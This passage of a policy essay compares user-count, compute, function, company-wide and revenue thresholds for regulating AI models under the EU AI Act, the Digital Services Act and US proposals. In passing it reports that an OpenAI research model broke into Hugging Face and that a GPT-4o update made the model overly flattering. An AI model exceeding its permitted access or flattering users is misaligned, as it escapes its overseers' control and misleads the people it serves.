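Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, propose four more criteria: how closely a measure tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it keeps up with change. They prefer compute to measures of company size and suggest pairing it with capability tests. User counts do well on the last criterion because 45 million people remain a tenth of the EU's population, while a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

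### A count that comes after release

Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that regulators can count a model's users only after release, when it may be too late to catch a danger. This objection is decisive for some duties, such as preventing theft during training. Bommasani and colleagues also doubt that a test that a model can meet only after release can support rules about training data.

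The objection is much weaker for harm from wide use, which grows with the number of users. The largest services also already have their users when they adopt a new model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it knew that GPT-5 would reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. A law that counts users by service could require tests before a replacement like this.

New services still have no user count at launch. China's companion rules address this by requiring an assessment before launch as well as a later one. A service may also grow faster than the regulator can act. If a chatbot started with one million users and doubled every month, it would pass 45 million in about five and a half months, well before the EU could designate it if the process took as long as it did for ChatGPT. A simple duty to report reaching five million users would give the regulator roughly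 three months' warning before the service passed 45 million.

### Popular services that are safe

A user threshold can also put heavy duties on a service that does little harm, as Wikipedia's owners fear will happen in Britain. The higher estimate of what the Digital Services Act costs a large platform is €260 million a year. That would be only about €1.40 for each of ChatGPT's 185.6 million search users in the EU, but nearly €6 per user for a service just above the threshold, which could be ruinous for a charity or a free chatbot.

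Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a company from some duties if its model has gone months without materially contributing to a particular risk. Popular services are in a good position to earn such an exemption because a record without harm across more users is stronger evidence that the risk per user is low. If 100 million people used a chatbot for a year and nobody suffered a certain serious harm, the yearly risk per user would probably be below three in 100 million. With 10,000 users, the same record would show only that the risk was probably below three in 10,000.

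Exempting models with a clean record works for harms that people notice and report, such as poisoning after bad medical advice. A slow change in political opinion would not show up in the record. A clean record is also weak evidence about whether a powerful model might cause a single disaster, so the same exemption would be dangerous for a restricted frontier model.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest considering a full exemption for cheap, high-volume services that would not be viable with the extra costs, and they give some chatbots as examples. That would exempt some of the services that could do the most harm through wide use. It would be better to keep a few inexpensive duties for these services, such as testing updates and reporting serious incidents.

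### Harm from ordinary systems

The main complaint about compute thresholds is that they miss harm from simple systems. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which used a fairly simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm used personal details such as dual nationality and income, and wrongly flagged many people from minorities and poor families. Some of them faced unjust debts or lost custody of their children, and some died by suicide.

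This case supports rules based on what a system does, which here was deciding whom to investigate for fraud. Neither a threshold of 45 million users nor one of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered the system. The tax agency was its only user, so a count of users would have left out the people it harmed.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that such thresholds don't suit every harm. Transformer names racial bias and sexual images made without consent as problems that need other rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registering a model with the government. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer only has to do extra paperwork. This defence is convincing as long as rules for the other harms exist and the duties remain light.

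The AI Act makes the gap harder to close because it builds its threshold into its definition of risk. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, the prevailing reading is that a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

The paper recommends defining systemic risk by harm alone and stating separately which developers have duties. A legislature could then exempt small companies or old models to save money without pretending that those models were safe. This approach seems right, and it would let the Commission add a user test without arguing over whether a popular chatbot was advanced enough.

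### Combining the tests

A law can combine capability and reach in several ways. The next table applies five designs to four invented companies. Two have chatbots with 300 million users, one running on a frontier model and the other on a modest model. The third lets forty organisations use a frontier model, and the fourth runs a companion app with 400,000 users.

| Design | Popular frontier chatbot | Popular modest chatbot | Restricted frontier model | Small companion app |
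|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either test is enough | All duties | All duties | All duties | None |
| Both tests are necessary | All duties | None | None | None |
| Each test has its own duties | Both sets | Duties for wide use | Duties for capability | None |
| Function: companion chatbots | Companion duties, if people use it for company | Companion duties, if people use it for company | None | Companion duties |
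| Spending on AI research | All duties | All duties, if it spends enough | All duties | None |

Applying obligations only to models that meet both a usage test and a capability test imposes the least burden, but it exempts a dangerous model with few users and a harmful chatbot that runs on an old model. It makes sense only for duties that depend on both usage and capability, such as a detailed study of what happens when a large population starts using a new frontier model.

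If meeting either test triggers every duty, as in the Council's 2023 draft, the rules cover three of the four companies but waste effort. Suppose the duties for wide use cost $10 million a year and those for capability cost $20 million. The three companies would then pay $90 million a year, but only $60 million if each test triggered its own duties. They would save the $30 million now spent on checking a model with forty customers for its effect on public opinion and guarding the weights of a mediocre model as if they were dangerous.

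Separate duties therefore look like the best of these designs for large companies. Duties triggered by wide use would include testing updates for flattery, studying what users do with medical advice, and comparing answers with those of rival chatbots. Duties triggered by capability would cover dangerous skills, theft of the model and the developer's own use of it. A company with a popular frontier chatbot would have both sets.

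The EU already has something like this design, because the AI Act uses a compute threshold and the Digital Services Act uses a threshold based on user numbers. Its weakness is that some risks arise only when a model is combined with a platform, as Grok was with X. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* warns that separate assessments can miss such combinations.

The AI Act doesn't solve this problem. Its Recital 118 keeps the Council draft's presumption that complying with the Digital Services Act is generally enough for a model inside a very large service. The paper argues that this can work only with a joint assessment, in which the company examines how the model and the platform change each other's risks and what new risks the combination creates. Microsoft, for example, would have to study how a chatbot changes what people find through Bing, as well as how safely the model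 answers on its own.

Separate duties still miss the small companion app, so a law also needs some rules based on function. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, however, that rules about uses can apply far too broadly. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Under the bill's wording, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the network's algorithm.

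That is a good argument against covering every important decision, but a weaker one against California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which covers one kind of product and puts the duties on the company that runs it. A shop that uses an ordinary assistant to write a job advertisement has nothing to assess under that law.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, would apply the rules to a whole company once it spent enough on AI research. They compare frontier developers with banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they regulate banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot is more like a bank account in this respect if its developer keeps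 updating it, because its risks can also change after release.

A developer could report at regular intervals whether any of its models had shown dangerous new abilities, and report major decisions in between. This would avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. It would also cover unreleased models, including the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face. It might not have stopped the update that made GPT-4o too flattering, because OpenAI would probably not have reported that update as a major decision.

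A company might try to avoid the obligations by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They expect frontier developers would still need their own rules even then, but admit they don't have a very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They see a stronger case for investing heavily in defending power grids and other critical infrastructure.

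Bommasani and colleagues caution against using general measures of company size as triggers. Anthropic and OpenAI had few employees compared with other influential companies, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an important model. A large bank or carmaker might cross a size threshold while only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research would usually exclude the carmaker, but it could still miss an efficient developer like DeepSeek.

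Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible compromise to regulate the whole company if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators could add the number of users as another trigger. A company with a popular chatbot of modest ability would then have to examine how it tests and releases updates, even if it spent too little on research to be covered otherwise.

The legal publication Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is actively considering a different kind of company-based regulation, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, which would have the force of law, and could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation. It would also still need a trigger, because someone would have to define which companies are frontier developers.

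### Revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that revenue is a better test than compute or training costs. Start-ups may raise and spend huge sums on training before they earn much, so a spending test can cover them along with the largest technology companies. A company with substantial revenue has succeeded in the market and can afford lawyers and auditors.

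The cases also show how uncertain the cost of a model can be. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by further training a Llama model on reasoning examples from its own system. By one estimate, the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta cost closer to $1 billion. A law based on training costs would have to choose a figure somewhere in that range.

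Both wrote the article for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so gains when start-ups have fewer duties. That is a reason to look closely at the numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. They discuss favourably a $100 billion threshold from a Texas proposal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned anywhere near that much at the time, so the threshold would have exempted the two best-known specialist developers of frontier models.

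A company's revenue indicates whether it can pay for safety work but says little about how much of that work it needs to do. A free chatbot can reach 300 million people before it earns much, and a laboratory with a dangerous model may have no customers. Revenue works better as an extra condition for the most expensive duties, such as the independent audits in California's SB 1119.
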